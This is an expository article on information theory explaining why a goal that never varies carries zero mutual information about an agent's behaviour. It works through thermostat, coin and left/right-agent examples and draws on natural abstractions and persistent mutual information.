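# Why a fixed goal carries no measurable information unless goals vary across an ensemble

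## What does it mean for a goal to carry information about distant behaviour?

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to study communication, and researchers have since applied it to genes, brains, markets and agents. An agent, in this loose sense, is any system whose behaviour people find it useful to describe as pursuing a goal, such as a thermostat, a chess player or an AI model that works for hours on one task.

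When an agent pursues a single goal from beginning to end, the standard information-theoretic measure gives that goal a value of zero, even though it affects everything the agent does, early and late. Understanding why anyone would expect a different value requires a few definitions and one idea about what survives over long distances.

### Entropy, mutual information and the ensemble behind them

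A random variable, such as the result of a coin toss or the temperature at noon tomorrow, is a quantity that can take different values, each with some probability. The probabilities belong to a set of cases, and that set, together with a probability for each case, is an ensemble. *Probability, Entropy, Inference*, a set of study notes on David MacKay's textbook, describes an ensemble as an outcome, the values it can take, and the probabilities of those values. The notes add that the term seems redundant, because "random variable" usually serves the same purpose. The term is still useful as a reminder to ask which cases the probabilities cover. Physicists use the word in a related way. In 1902 J. Willard Gibbs introduced the ensemble as a large collection of imaginary copies of one system, each in a state that the real system might occupy.

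The entropy of a random variable is its uncertainty in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values of X. *Shannon entropy*, a review of the concept across probability, information theory and physics, credits the definition to Shannon's work of 1948. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has none, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

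Mutual information applies to two variables at once. TU Berlin's *Mutual Information*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the definition as

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y in the same case. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if the variables were unrelated. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put the same quantity in terms of entropies, which makes it easier to compute by hand:

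I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

If we toss two fair coins, each has 1 bit of entropy and the pair has 2, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If we toss one coin and write the result down twice, each copy has 1 bit, but the pair also has only 1, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. This illustrates a general rule in the MIT notes that the mutual information of a discrete variable with itself equals its entropy.

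Conditional mutual information is what two variables still share, on average, once one knows a third:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(X,Y|Z).

Here H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty left in X after learning Z. If Z is a coin toss and we have two copies of its result, knowing Z already reveals both copies, so the information they share drops from 1 bit to 0. Learning Z can also increase shared information. If Z is whether two separate coins match, anyone who knows Z can work out either coin from the other, so the shared information rises from 0 bits to 1.

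### What survives at a distance

The idea about long distances comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. His Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, describe an abstraction as a summary of the information about part of the world that is relevant "far away". An astronomer who predicts the path of the sun can treat other stars as points with a mass, because nothing else about them matters at that distance. In a May 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave the example of a water bottle on the table. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but because it is solid, six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

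Conditional mutual information turns this into a test. Let X be the detailed state of some part of the world and f(X) a summary of it. The summary keeps everything relevant far away if

I(X;Y|f(X)) = 0

for every Y that lies far from X. Once one has the summary, the remaining detail is no help in predicting anything distant.

Wentworth's main physical example is a gas in a sealed, insulated box, which he pictures as a set of frictionless billiard balls. In the AXRP interview he estimates that each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's angle of travel. Thirty collisions therefore multiply the error by about a billion, and a molecule of ordinary air undergoes that many in a few billionths of a second. Any measurement of the starting positions, however precise, soon becomes useless for predicting where the particles are. But collisions pass energy between particles without changing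 the total, so a rough measurement of the total energy today is an equally good measurement of it next week.

An idealised gas is deterministic and reversible, so its exact state at one time fixes its exact state at every other, and in a strict sense its motion destroys no information. But on Wentworth's account, the coarse features of the later state come to depend on ever finer digits of the earlier one, and no instrument can measure that earlier state so precisely.

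The shared information can be calculated exactly in a toy system whose state consists of a label, three binary digits long, and an endless string of random binary digits. At every step the system drops the first digit of the string and moves the rest up one place. The label never changes. An observer reads the label and the first ten digits of the string. If all eight possible labels are equally likely, the reading at the start and the reading five steps later share 8 bits: three for the label and five for the digits that appear in both. Readings ten or forty steps apart share only the label's 3 bits. The label plays the role of the energy. Given the label, readings forty steps apart share no further information, so the label passes the test for a summary.

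Wentworth's telephone theorem is a general result named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It applies when influence travels only through neighbouring regions, stage by stage. Mutual information with the original message cannot rise from one stage to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. Only information that later stages conserve almost perfectly therefore survives over a long distance. The theorem doesn't limit how many quantities survive, and the Topos Institute slides present the claim that a few numbers usually suffice as an empirical finding. Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed the approach into a theory of "natural latents", listed among the later work in Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

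Interviewing Wentworth for AXRP, Daniel Filan pressed him on where the probabilities come from if the balls obey deterministic laws. Wentworth answered that they come from the observer's limited access. Many different arrangements of the balls look the same to a person with a ruler, and a nanometre's difference between two of them soon matters a great deal. He also described how one might measure the mutual information between a person and a billiard table. The person guesses where the balls are, somebody else measures the positions to the nanometre, and one applies the formula to how well the guesses match. That seems right, but it needs more than one arrangement of the balls, because a single guess about a single arrangement gives no frequencies to put into the formula.

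The same condition applies in the gas example, where a quantity belongs in the summary only if it persists and could have had a different value. Energy is useful information about the future of the gas because it might have been higher or lower. The volume of the box and the number of particles persist too, but Wentworth at first leaves them out of his summary and treats them as fixed background. He adds them for situations where the box might grow or shrink, or where particles might enter or leave. Energy, volume and particle number together then contain the same information as the familiar state variables of an ideal gas, such as pressure, volume and temperature.

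### Distance as time

Wentworth models the world as a large graph of causes and effects and draws nested boundaries in it, so that whatever lies within a boundary can affect what lies outside only through that boundary. (Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket.) Moving outward through the boundaries counts as moving further away, so distance need not be spatial. In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that this gives no way to tell three units of distance from ten, since the boundaries can be packed tightly or loosely. Wentworth agreed. The theorem concerns the limit as the number of boundaries grows and does not provide a way to measure distance.

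For an agent, the natural boundaries are moments in time, and a convenient unit is one step in its record. A step could be a move in a chess game, a temperature reading in a thermostat's log, or an output or command in an AI model's work on a task. The distance between two stretches of behaviour is the number of steps between them, and they are distant when that number is large. The gas example also used distance in time, from today to next week.

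A moment in time separates past from future only if we count everything present at that moment, including whatever the agent has stored. A dial setting or a memory inside the agent can connect step 1 with step 40 even if it leaves no trace in the visible record of the steps between, and a goal is the sort of thing an agent might store this way.

By the time of the interview, Wentworth had begun to think of agents as things that optimise at a distance. He argued that a system that arranges only the contents of a one-centimetre cube around itself is of little interest to anyone, except insofar as it affects the world further away. An agent that wants to influence distant things has to act through the few quantities whose effects reach that far.

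Wentworth's favourite living example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Sugar readings are very noisy at its scale, so the cell tracks the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the trend is upward. When the trend turns downward, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists readily describe this behaviour in terms of goals and decisions, but Wentworth points out that their models are dynamical systems with the occasional feedback loop, and that nobody has a good method for inferring a goal from the equations.

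In a long film of one such cell, every tumble would randomise the cell's heading, and after enough tumbles its first heading would not help predict where it will swim next. Its tendency to climb the sugar gradient would last throughout the film. The headings seem to be like the positions of the gas particles, and the tendency like the energy.

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. The set point affects tonight's temperature as much as it affected yesterday's, while the effect of a window opened yesterday has gone. A chess player's opening moves may help little in predicting move 40, because the opponent will have replied thirty-nine times by then. But the player's wish to win shapes move 40 as it shaped move 1, and makes it unlikely that the player will give away the queen for nothing. If abstractions are the information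 about a system that remains relevant at a distance, a persistent goal ought to be among the best abstractions of an agent.

Goal information is the mutual information between an agent's goal, treated as a random variable G, and its observed behaviour. Suppose that the thermostats in a large block of flats have set points of 17, 19, 21 or 23 °C, in equal numbers, and that nobody ever touches the dials. G then has an entropy of 2 bits. If each room stays within half a degree of its set point, a day of readings from a flat chosen at random is enough to identify its set point. Because the set points never change, the goal information is 2 bits for a day in January and still 2 bits for a day in December.

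A single house has one thermostat, set to 21 °C on the day of installation and never changed. It works the same way as the thermostats in the flats, and its set point controls the heating just as much. But G has only one value, with probability 1, so its entropy is zero. The two bits in the building came from differences between flats, and a single house with a fixed set point has no such differences. The goal information is therefore zero bits in both January and December, even though the set point determines when the boiler fires in both months.

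## Why is the information exactly zero when the goal never varies?

The information is exactly zero for the thermostat in the single house because of how mutual information is defined, so a longer record or a finer instrument would not change it. The first of two short proofs uses only the entropy of the goal. The second compares the behaviour that each goal produces with the behaviour of the whole ensemble, and it also shows why the information is sometimes zero even when goals vary.

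A very simple agent makes the numbers easy to follow. At each step it moves left or right. It wants one of the two directions, and it moves in that direction with probability 0.9, independently at every step. G is the direction it wants and B is a single move. Such agents could belong to any of three ensembles:

- a balanced ensemble, in which half the agents want left and half want right;
- a lopsided ensemble, in which 99 agents in 100 want right;
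- a single-goal ensemble, in which every agent wants right.

An agent that wants right behaves identically in all three. It moves right nine times in ten, whatever the other agents want.

### The entropy bound

The joint entropy H(G,B) equals H(B) + H(G|B), so the formula for mutual information in terms of entropies simplifies to

I(G;B) = H(G) − H(G|B).

H(G|B), the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the behaviour is known, is never negative. Behaviour therefore can't remove more uncertainty about the goal than there was to begin with, so I(G;B) can't exceed H(G). If G always has the same value, H(G) is zero, and because mutual information is never negative, I(G;B) must be zero too.

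The argument holds for any B, whether B is one move, a million moves, distant behaviour or a complete record of the agent's internal states. A constant goal also has no entropy given any third variable Z, so I(G;B|Z) is zero too.

The bound is 1 bit in the balanced ensemble and 0.081 bits in the lopsided one. A single unreliable move carries less than the bound in either case. Since mutual information is symmetric, the exact amount is H(B) − H(B|G), the uncertainty of a move minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the goal. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits in every ensemble, because an agent with a known goal still moves the wrong way one time in ten.

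In the balanced ensemble, half of all moves go right, so H(B) is 1 bit and one move carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the goal, where 0.469 bits is the uncertainty about the move that remains once the goal is known. In the lopsided ensemble, 89.2% of moves go right, so H(B) is 0.494 bits and one move carries 0.025 bits. In the single-goal ensemble, 90% of moves go right, so H(B) is 0.469 bits and one move carries 0 bits.

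*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) interprets this difference as the variability in an effect due to variability in its cause. On that reading, the information is zero because all the variation in the single-goal agents' moves comes from their error rate.

### Each goal against the mixture

The other proof needs a way to compare two distributions. The divergence of P from Q (in full, the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is

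D(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) log₂ [ P(b) / Q(b) ].

The relative entropy between P and Q is the average log-likelihood ratio, in bits, when P is the true distribution. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a proof that it is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same.

Let P_g be the distribution of behaviour among agents with goal g. The mixture M is the distribution of behaviour across the whole ensemble, with each goal weighted by its probability. If we write p(g,b) as p(g) P_g(b) in the definition of mutual information, a factor of p(g) cancels and we get

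I(G;B) = Σ p(g) D(P_g‖M).

Goal information is the average divergence of each goal's behaviour from the mixture. If there is only one goal, it has a weight of 1, so the mixture is that goal's own behaviour. The divergence of a distribution from itself is zero, so the goal information is exactly zero.

This formula also shows where the information in the lopsided ensemble comes from. The mixture there is 89.2% right and 10.8% left, almost the same as the 90% and 10% of an agent that wants right, so the divergence for those agents is only about 0.0005 bits. The agents that want left have a divergence of 2.44 bits and account for about 98% of the total of 0.025 bits, although they make up only one case in a hundred. If we replace them one by one with agents that want right, the mixture approaches the behaviour of the majority and the information falls smoothly, reaching exactly zero when every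 agent has the same goal.

The theory has long treated information as dependent on cases the observer never saw. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, wrote that the information conveyed is "not an intrinsic property of the individual message". In his example, two countries each capture a soldier, and each soldier's wife later receives the message "I am well". One country lets prisoners choose between several reports on their health, while the other permits only this one. The first wife learns something about her husband's health from the message, but the second does not.

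In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study the mutual information between a person's goal and the resulting sequence of states. They describe it as a property of the ensemble of behaviours that different goals would produce, not of any single stretch of behaviour. They also point out that every information quantity involving the goal depends on the probabilities assigned to the candidate goals.

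### Zero information does not mean zero effect

If the goal never varies, it carries no information about behaviour. It may still affect behaviour, and someone may still be able to learn it from behaviour.

The effect of a goal is a matter of what would happen if somebody changed it. Statisticians write do(G = right) for an intervention that sets G to "right" from outside. The average causal effect, one of the measures that Janzing and colleagues review, is the resulting difference in probability:

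P(B = right | do(G = right)) − P(B = right | do(G = left)) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

This calculation doesn't use the proportions of the ensemble, so the effect is 0.8 even when every agent wants right. Similarly, turning the thermostat down from 21 °C to 17 °C would make the house colder in winter, even if nobody ever touches the dial.

In *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016) distinguish a cause's "factual" influence, which depends on how often the cause actually occurs, from its "potential" influence. They imagine a city with very few smokers where smoking always causes lung cancer. Smoking's factual influence there is small, but its potential influence is very high. This city is like an ensemble in which the goal rarely varies. A fixed goal is the extreme case, like a city where everybody smokes. Knowing that a resident smoked would not help a doctor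 there predict who would fall ill, even if smoking caused every case.

Researchers disagree about which of these should be called causal strength. Gao and colleagues favour channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any mix of causes could produce. For the left/right agent this is 0.531 bits, which the balanced ensemble achieves. Janzing and colleagues instead require causal strength to equal the mutual information when one variable simply causes another, so a fixed goal would have a causal strength of zero. They prefer this because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data, and because they want to know how much frequently observed changes matter.

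That is a sensible preference for a data analyst, but a strength of zero in this sense doesn't mean that changing the goal would change nothing. Janzing and colleagues assume that a cause has definite effects even at values that never occur, though they add that observational data alone cannot reveal those effects. When the goal is fixed, the effect of 0.8 is still real, but measuring it requires changing the goal or already knowing how the agent would behave with a different one.

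An agent's moves can also carry information about its goal even when they usually fail to achieve it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, if all the candidate goals are equally likely, swapping the outcomes of different goals leaves the mutual information unchanged. Suppose we rewire the agent so that it moves left nine times in ten when its goal is to go right, and vice versa. The agent now usually goes the wrong way, but in the balanced ensemble one move still carries 0.531 bits about the goal, because an observer who knows about the rewiring can identify the goal just as well as before.

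### Zero information does not prevent learning

A move to the right is nine times as likely from an agent that wants right as from one that wants left. It therefore favours "right" by log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A move to the left favours "left" by the same amount. An agent that really wants right produces the first kind of evidence 90% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time, so on average each move favours the true goal over its rival by

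0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 = 0.8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.54 bits.

This is the divergence of right-wanting agents' behaviour from left-wanting agents' behaviour. Like the causal effect, it does not depend on the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Entropy of the goal | Information in one move | Effect of changing the goal | Average evidence per move for "right" over "left", if the agent wants right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
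| Balanced | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.8 | 2.54 bits |
| Lopsided (99 to 1) | 0.081 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.8 | 2.54 bits |
| Single goal | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.8 | 2.54 bits |

If an agent moves right nine times and left once, the evidence favours the goal "right" over "left" by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. A person who began by thinking the two goals equally likely would now be practically certain that the agent's goal was "right", even if every other agent in its ensemble had the same goal.

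Both figures can be correct because mutual information measures how much an observer who starts with the ensemble's probabilities learns on average. In the lopsided ensemble, the observer starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of right. One move to the right raises the odds to 891 to 1, and one move to the left lowers them to 11 to 1. Each move changes the odds by a factor of nine, as it would in the balanced ensemble, but the best guess is "right" either way. A move to the left even increases the observer's uncertainty, from 0.081 bits to 0.414, which is possible because mutual information is an average over observations.

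In the single-goal ensemble, the observer starts out certain. Evidence can't make a certain observer any more certain, so the information is zero. But this is because the observer has nothing left to learn about the goal, and a person who doesn't know the ensemble may have a great deal to learn. (Whether that person's own uncertainty should count as variation in the goal is a separate question.)

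To learn this way, the observer must have both candidate goals in mind and know how often an agent with each goal would move right. The 2.54 bits measure support for one goal against one particular rival, not against a third possibility that nobody has considered. With only one system to study, it may be hard to tell where a suitable rival should come from.

### Why variation alone is not enough

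The mixture formula implies that goal information is zero if and only if every goal in the ensemble produces the same distribution of behaviour. An ensemble with a single goal meets this condition automatically, but an ensemble with many goals can meet it too.

Suppose half the agents want to reach a door on the right, the other half want to reach a window on the right, and all of them move right with probability 0.9. The entropy of the goal is now 1 bit, so the entropy bound allows up to 1 bit of information. But both groups behave identically, so the mixture of their behaviours is the same as each group's behaviour. Both divergences from the mixture are therefore zero, and the moves carry no information about the goal.

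In this case the other two claims are also true. Switching an agent's goal from the door to the window doesn't affect its moves. Each move is equally likely under either goal, so an observer couldn't tell which goal the agent has, however many moves they watched. The information is zero for a different reason than it is with the fixed goal, and an observer can't tell which reason applies from the value alone.

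During a heatwave, every room in the block of flats is warmer than 23 °C, so every thermostat leaves the heating off. Their set points still differ, with 2 bits of entropy, but a record of when the heating came on would give no information about them in July, although it would identify them in January.

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar case in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, which concerns agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. Their agent stands on a line of whole numbers and can move only one place up or down at a time. There are infinitely many possible goals, but at any moment every goal above the agent calls for the same action. An agent at 0 heading for 3 takes the same first three steps as one heading for 7, so those steps carry no information about which of the two goals it has, and only a longer record can distinguish the two goals.

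Hyeon and colleagues use conditional mutual information to test whether a compressed description of a goal keeps everything an agent needs to choose its action. If G is the goal, Z the description, S the agent's position and A the best action, the test is whether I(A;G|S,Z) = 0. A description that records only whether the goal is above or below the agent passes at every position short of the goal, because no other detail of the goal affects the next move. A description that records only the distance fails: if the goal is equally likely to be one place above or one place below, the distance is 1 in both cases, and I(A;G|S,Z) is one bit.

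Goals that call for the same behaviour can also distort a measurement without reducing it to zero. If we divide the agents that want right into door-seekers and window-seekers and give all three goals equal weight, the information in one move drops from 0.531 bits to 0.479, although what the agents can do hasn't changed. For this reason, Gao and colleagues object to giving every possible cause equal weight. Channel capacity stays at 0.531 bits because it depends only on the range of behaviour available. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, those behaviours can carry at most 1 bit of information about the goal.

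An incomplete record may carry no information about the goal, even when different goals call for different behaviour. Suppose a lamp lights up at random on the left or the right, and half the agents want to move towards it while the other half want to move away. All of them succeed every time. Each kind of agent moves right half the time, so a list of moves alone carries 0 bits about the goal. If the list also includes the lamp's position, a single move identifies the goal, and the information is 1 bit.

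## How does a persistent goal show up between early and late behaviour?

The calculations so far compare behaviour with the goal behind it, which works only if somebody knows each agent's goal. An observer who doesn't know the goals can still measure how much an agent's early moves help to predict its late ones. A run is one agent's behaviour from start to finish, and a persistent goal usually adds to this information across time, provided that the goal differs between runs.

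### Memory and the goal's share

Let E be an early stretch of a run and L a late one. The information they share splits into two parts:

I(E;L) = I(E;L|G) + [ I(G;E) + I(G;L) − I(G;E,L) ].

To derive this, we write I(E;L) and I(E;L|G) as sums of entropies and subtract the second from the first. The difference H(E) − H(E|G) is the information that the early stretch carries about the goal. The corresponding differences for the late stretch, and for the two stretches together, are the information that those carry about the goal.

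I(E;L|G) is the information that early and late behaviour share among agents with the same goal. It measures ordinary memory. For example, the walls of a house store heat, so the temperature at eight o'clock is a good guide to the temperature at five past. The bracketed term is the goal's contribution. It adds the information that early and late behaviour each give about the goal separately, then subtracts the information they give together, so it counts what they both reveal about the goal.

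Crutchfield and Marzen (2018) use this decomposition in *Signatures of Infinity* for any parameter that stays constant within a run. They write the bracket in the equivalent form H(G) + H(G|E,L) − H(G|E) − H(G|L).

In the balanced ensemble, where half the left/right agents want each direction, an agent's moves are independent once we know its goal, so the memory term is zero. One move carries 0.531 bits about the goal and two moves together carry 0.742 bits. The goal's share is therefore

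0.531 + 0.531 − 0.742 = 0.320 bits.

We can check this without mentioning the goal. Two moves by the same agent match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each move is equally likely to go left or right, so the shared information is 1 bit minus the 0.680-bit entropy of an 82/18 coin, or 0.320 bits. Neither calculation uses the distance between the moves, so moves 1 and 1,000,000 share as much information as moves 1 and 2.

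In the single-goal ensemble, every term in the bracket is zero, because none can exceed the entropy of the goal, which is zero. Only memory could connect early moves with late ones, and this agent has none, so they share 0 bits of information at every distance.

Variation in goals doesn't guarantee a positive share, however. Suppose every agent makes its first move at random, and half the agents aim to repeat that move at step 100 while the other half aim to do the opposite. The goal varies, lasts for the whole run and, together with the first move, completely determines the late move. Yet an observer who sees only the first move can't predict the late move better than chance, so the two moves share 0 bits. Among agents with the same goal they share 1 bit, so the bracket is −1 bit. An observer can identify the goal from both moves together but learns nothing about it from either one alone.

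### A coin of random bias

Crutchfield and Marzen's main example is a coin with a random bias. Each run starts by picking a bias, which then stays fixed for an endless series of tosses. Tosses within a run are independent once the bias is known, so past tosses don't help an observer who knows it predict future ones. But an observer who doesn't know the bias can learn about it from past tosses. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, two single tosses from the same run share 0.082 bits of information, and longer stretches share more.

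After M tosses, the observer knows the bias to within an error of about 1/√M. That leaves roughly √M values of the bias that M tosses could tell apart, and identifying one of them takes about ½ log M bits. An early stretch of M tosses and a late stretch of N therefore carry about ½ log M and ½ log N bits about the bias, and the two together carry about ½ log(M + N). Putting these into the bracket gives

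I(E;L) ≈ ½ log M + ½ log N − ½ log(M + N) = ½ log [ MN / (M + N) ],

apart from a constant that does not grow with the number of tosses. A process with K continuous parameters has K/2 in place of ½. Crutchfield and Marzen derive the formula more carefully, from the fact that the observer's distribution over the parameters approaches a bell curve whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

With stretches of equal length, doubling both adds K/2 bits. Crutchfield and Marzen therefore suggest that the number of parameters could be estimated from how quickly the shared information grows. If one stretch is much shorter than the other, the formula reduces to about (K/2) log of the shorter length, because a long record of late behaviour can't make up for a short record of early behaviour.

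The growth never stops, because a continuous parameter can always be estimated more precisely. An agent would behave exactly like this coin if its wish to go right could have any strength, and a stronger wish made it more likely to move right. The growth depends only on the lengths of the two stretches. A gap of a million tosses between them would change nothing, because the bias is the same on both sides.

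Crutchfield and Marzen use the formula to reinterpret an earlier computer simulation by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby. The simulation followed a lattice of magnetic spins (tiny magnets that point up or down and influence their neighbours), and the shared information grew logarithmically there too. But the strength of the interactions changed at random every 400,000 steps, so the record was like runs of flips from different coins, joined end to end. Crutchfield and Marzen attribute the growth to these changes and argue that it would have to stop by the time the stretches of record were 400,000 steps long. They calculate that without the changes, a single spin's past and future would have shared a finite amount of information.

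### A finite choice of goals

If there are only finitely many goals, the observer eventually has nothing more to learn about them and the growth stops. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) gives an upper bound on the information shared by the whole past and the whole future of such a mixture. The bound is the entropy of the mixture, meaning the uncertainty about which component a run belongs to, plus the average information that past and future share within each component.

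One of his examples mixes two coins in equal numbers, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. Neither coin has any memory, so early and late flips share only information about which coin it is, which is at most 1 bit. The shared information approaches 1 bit slowly as the stretches get longer, because a run of luck can make either coin look like the other.

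The balanced ensemble of left/right agents is the same kind of mixture, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of a quarter and three quarters. These probabilities are easier to tell apart, so the shared information rises faster, from 0.320 bits for single moves to 0.562 for stretches of two, 0.917 for stretches of five and 0.995 for stretches of ten. In the lopsided ensemble, where 99 agents in 100 want right, it can't rise above 0.081 bits however long the stretches are.

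In the block of flats, a flat's January and December readings share 2 bits of information, which are the 2 bits of its set point. Goals that always produce the same behaviour, like the door and the window on the right, count as one goal here.

The limit doesn't measure how hard it is to identify the component. Crutchfield also mixes a fair coin with one that always lands heads, and the shared information again levels off at 1 bit. A single tail proves that the coin is fair, but any finite run of heads could still have come from the fair coin.

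### A goal that changes during the run

Now suppose that each agent's goal flips between right and left with probability 0.01 at every step. Half the agents start with each goal, and at each step an agent still moves in the direction it currently wants with probability 0.9.

After d steps, the chance that an agent has the same goal as before is ½(1 + 0.98ᵈ), because each step brings that chance 2% closer to one half. Two moves d steps apart therefore match with probability

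½(1 + 0.64 × 0.98ᵈ),

where 0.64 is the square of 0.8, the difference that the goal makes to a single move. At 100 steps this is 0.542, barely better than chance. The shared information is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with that bias, or 0.005 bits.

| Steps between the two moves | Goal varies between runs but never within one | Goal flips with probability 0.01 per step | Every agent always wants right |
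|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 bits | 0.306 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.320 bits | 0.207 bits | 0 bits |
| 50 | 0.320 bits | 0.040 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 | 0.320 bits | 0.005 bits | 0 bits |

In the flipping ensemble, the gap between an early stretch and a late one limits the information they share, however long the stretches are. The two are related only through the goal at the end of the early stretch and the goal at the start of the late one. If these goals are 100 steps apart, they share only 0.013 bits, so the two stretches can't share more than that even if each is a million moves long. In the ensemble where goals vary only between runs, long stretches share almost the full bit across any gap.

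About 37% of the agents in the flipping ensemble keep the same goal for 100 steps. Over that period, one that wants to go right behaves just like an agent with the same goal in either of the other ensembles. Yet two moves 100 steps apart share 0.320 bits, 0.005 bits or 0 bits of information, depending on which ensemble we count the agent in. The rate at which information decays in an agent's behaviour is therefore defined only for a specified ensemble.

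### What a single long run can show

In Crutchfield's informal definition, a process is ergodic if one sufficiently long run is enough to estimate its statistics. The single-goal ensemble is ergodic because all its runs have the same statistics. The flipping ensemble is also ergodic because any very long run spends about half its time on each goal. The balanced ensemble with fixed goals is nonergodic because half its moves go right overall, but the proportion in any single long run settles at either 90% or 10%.

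Suppose a researcher has only one long record, a log of a million moves by an agent that always wants to go right. Moves 100 steps apart match about 82% of the time. But 90% of the moves go right, and independent moves with that bias would also match 82% of the time, so the researcher would estimate that moves 100 steps apart share about 0 bits of information. The estimate would be the same whether the agent came from the balanced ensemble or the single-goal one.

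A log of the same length from an agent with a flipping goal contains about ten thousand goal changes. The same method gives roughly the right answers for this log, including 0.306 bits for neighbouring moves. The method therefore finds a trace of the goal in a single log when the goal keeps changing, but not when it is fixed.

Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, found a similar divide while modelling written language. In his model, a text is a series of statements about an infinite list of yes-or-no facts. Each statement gives the value of one fact, chosen at random, with some facts much more likely to be chosen than others. If the facts never change, like mathematical constants, the process is nonergodic. If each fact has some chance of flipping at every step, as facts about culture or geography might, the process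 is "mixing", which is stronger than ergodic and means that events far enough apart are almost independent.

There are infinitely many facts to learn, so the information shared by neighbouring stretches of n statements grows as a power of n, faster than the logarithmic growth for the random coin. Dębowski proves that it grows at the same rate when the facts change, provided they flip rarely enough compared with how often the text mentions them. Measurements on neighbouring stretches therefore can't always distinguish permanent facts from slowly changing ones. To tell them apart, one has to leave a gap between the stretches and measure how the shared information changes as the gap widens.

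### Persistent mutual information

Ball, Diakonova and MacKay (2010) turned this idea into a measure in *Quantifying Emergence in Terms of Persistent Mutual Information*. Persistent mutual information is the information that a system's history up to the present shares with its behaviour from some later time onwards, leaving out everything in between. The gap removes short-lived memory, and as it grows without limit, only permanent information remains.

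They developed the measure to study emergence, the appearance of large-scale patterns in systems with many parts. They call a pattern weakly emergent if one could have predicted it by watching other runs of the same system, and strongly emergent if one could predict it only from the past of the particular run. (Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by strong emergence, namely a property that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle.)

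Every cooling magnet ends up magnetised, so the magnetisation itself is weakly emergent. The direction of magnetisation differs between magnets and is permanent relative to microscopic timescales, so the direction is strongly emergent. If a system settles permanently into one of several such states, the persistent mutual information over an infinite time gap equals the entropy of the probability distribution over those states.

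The same goal can be weakly or strongly emergent, depending on the ensemble. If every agent prefers to move right, someone who has watched a few of them can predict that the next will move right nine times in ten, so its preference is weakly emergent and the measure gives 0 bits. In the balanced ensemble, watching other runs doesn't help predict which way the next agent will lean, so its preference is strongly emergent and the measure gives 1 bit. Ball and colleagues accept this dependence on the ensemble, writing that strong emergence can be diagnosed only by observing several independent runs, not from one long history.

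They allow one exception, for a system that repeats itself in a cycle. Its position in the cycle at a given moment is also a permanent choice, but an observer can sample every possible position from one run by starting the clock at different times. Their test case was the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x into λx(1 − x) at every step. For some values of λ the numbers settle into a cycle, and a cycle of length T should give log₂ T bits.

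For each value of λ, Ball and colleagues let the map settle for at least 100,000 steps and then compared 5,000 pairs of values 100,000 steps apart. Each time the cycle length doubled as λ rose, the measured information increased by 1 bit. Their theory gives zero information for fully chaotic motion. Neighbouring values are closely related in that case, but the past has no lasting influence that a measurement of limited precision could detect.

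Gmeiner (2018), in *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence*, later defined the measure formally and proved that it never exceeds the information shared by the past and future with no gap between them. He also states that the measure is zero for every process whose memory is limited to a fixed number of steps, which can't be true in general. In a sequence that strictly alternates between left and right, each step depends only on the one before it, but if the starting direction is random, the measure is 1 bit by Gmeiner's own result for periodic processes.

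Ara, James and Crutchfield (2015) make a sharper criticism, also centred on cycles, in *The Elusive Present*. They divide persistent mutual information into two parts: information that is also present in the behaviour during the gap, and elusive information, which the past and future share but the behaviour between them doesn't contain. They show that the elusive part vanishes as the gap grows for a broad class of processes, and they conjecture that this holds more widely. What remains over a long gap appears to depend only on periodicity. A noisy cycle of length three gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. When they repeated the analysis of the logistic map, the measure again recorded only the length of the cycle or the number of bands that the motion visits in turn. They conclude that the measure can't serve as a general detector of organisation.

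Their criticism is right for the processes they study, which are all stationary and ergodic. Agents with flipping goals are also stationary and ergodic, and their persistent mutual information falls to zero as the gap grows. But a mixture of runs with different permanent goals is nonergodic, so their analysis doesn't cover it. The balanced ensemble has a persistent mutual information of 1 bit, even though its behaviour contains no cycle.

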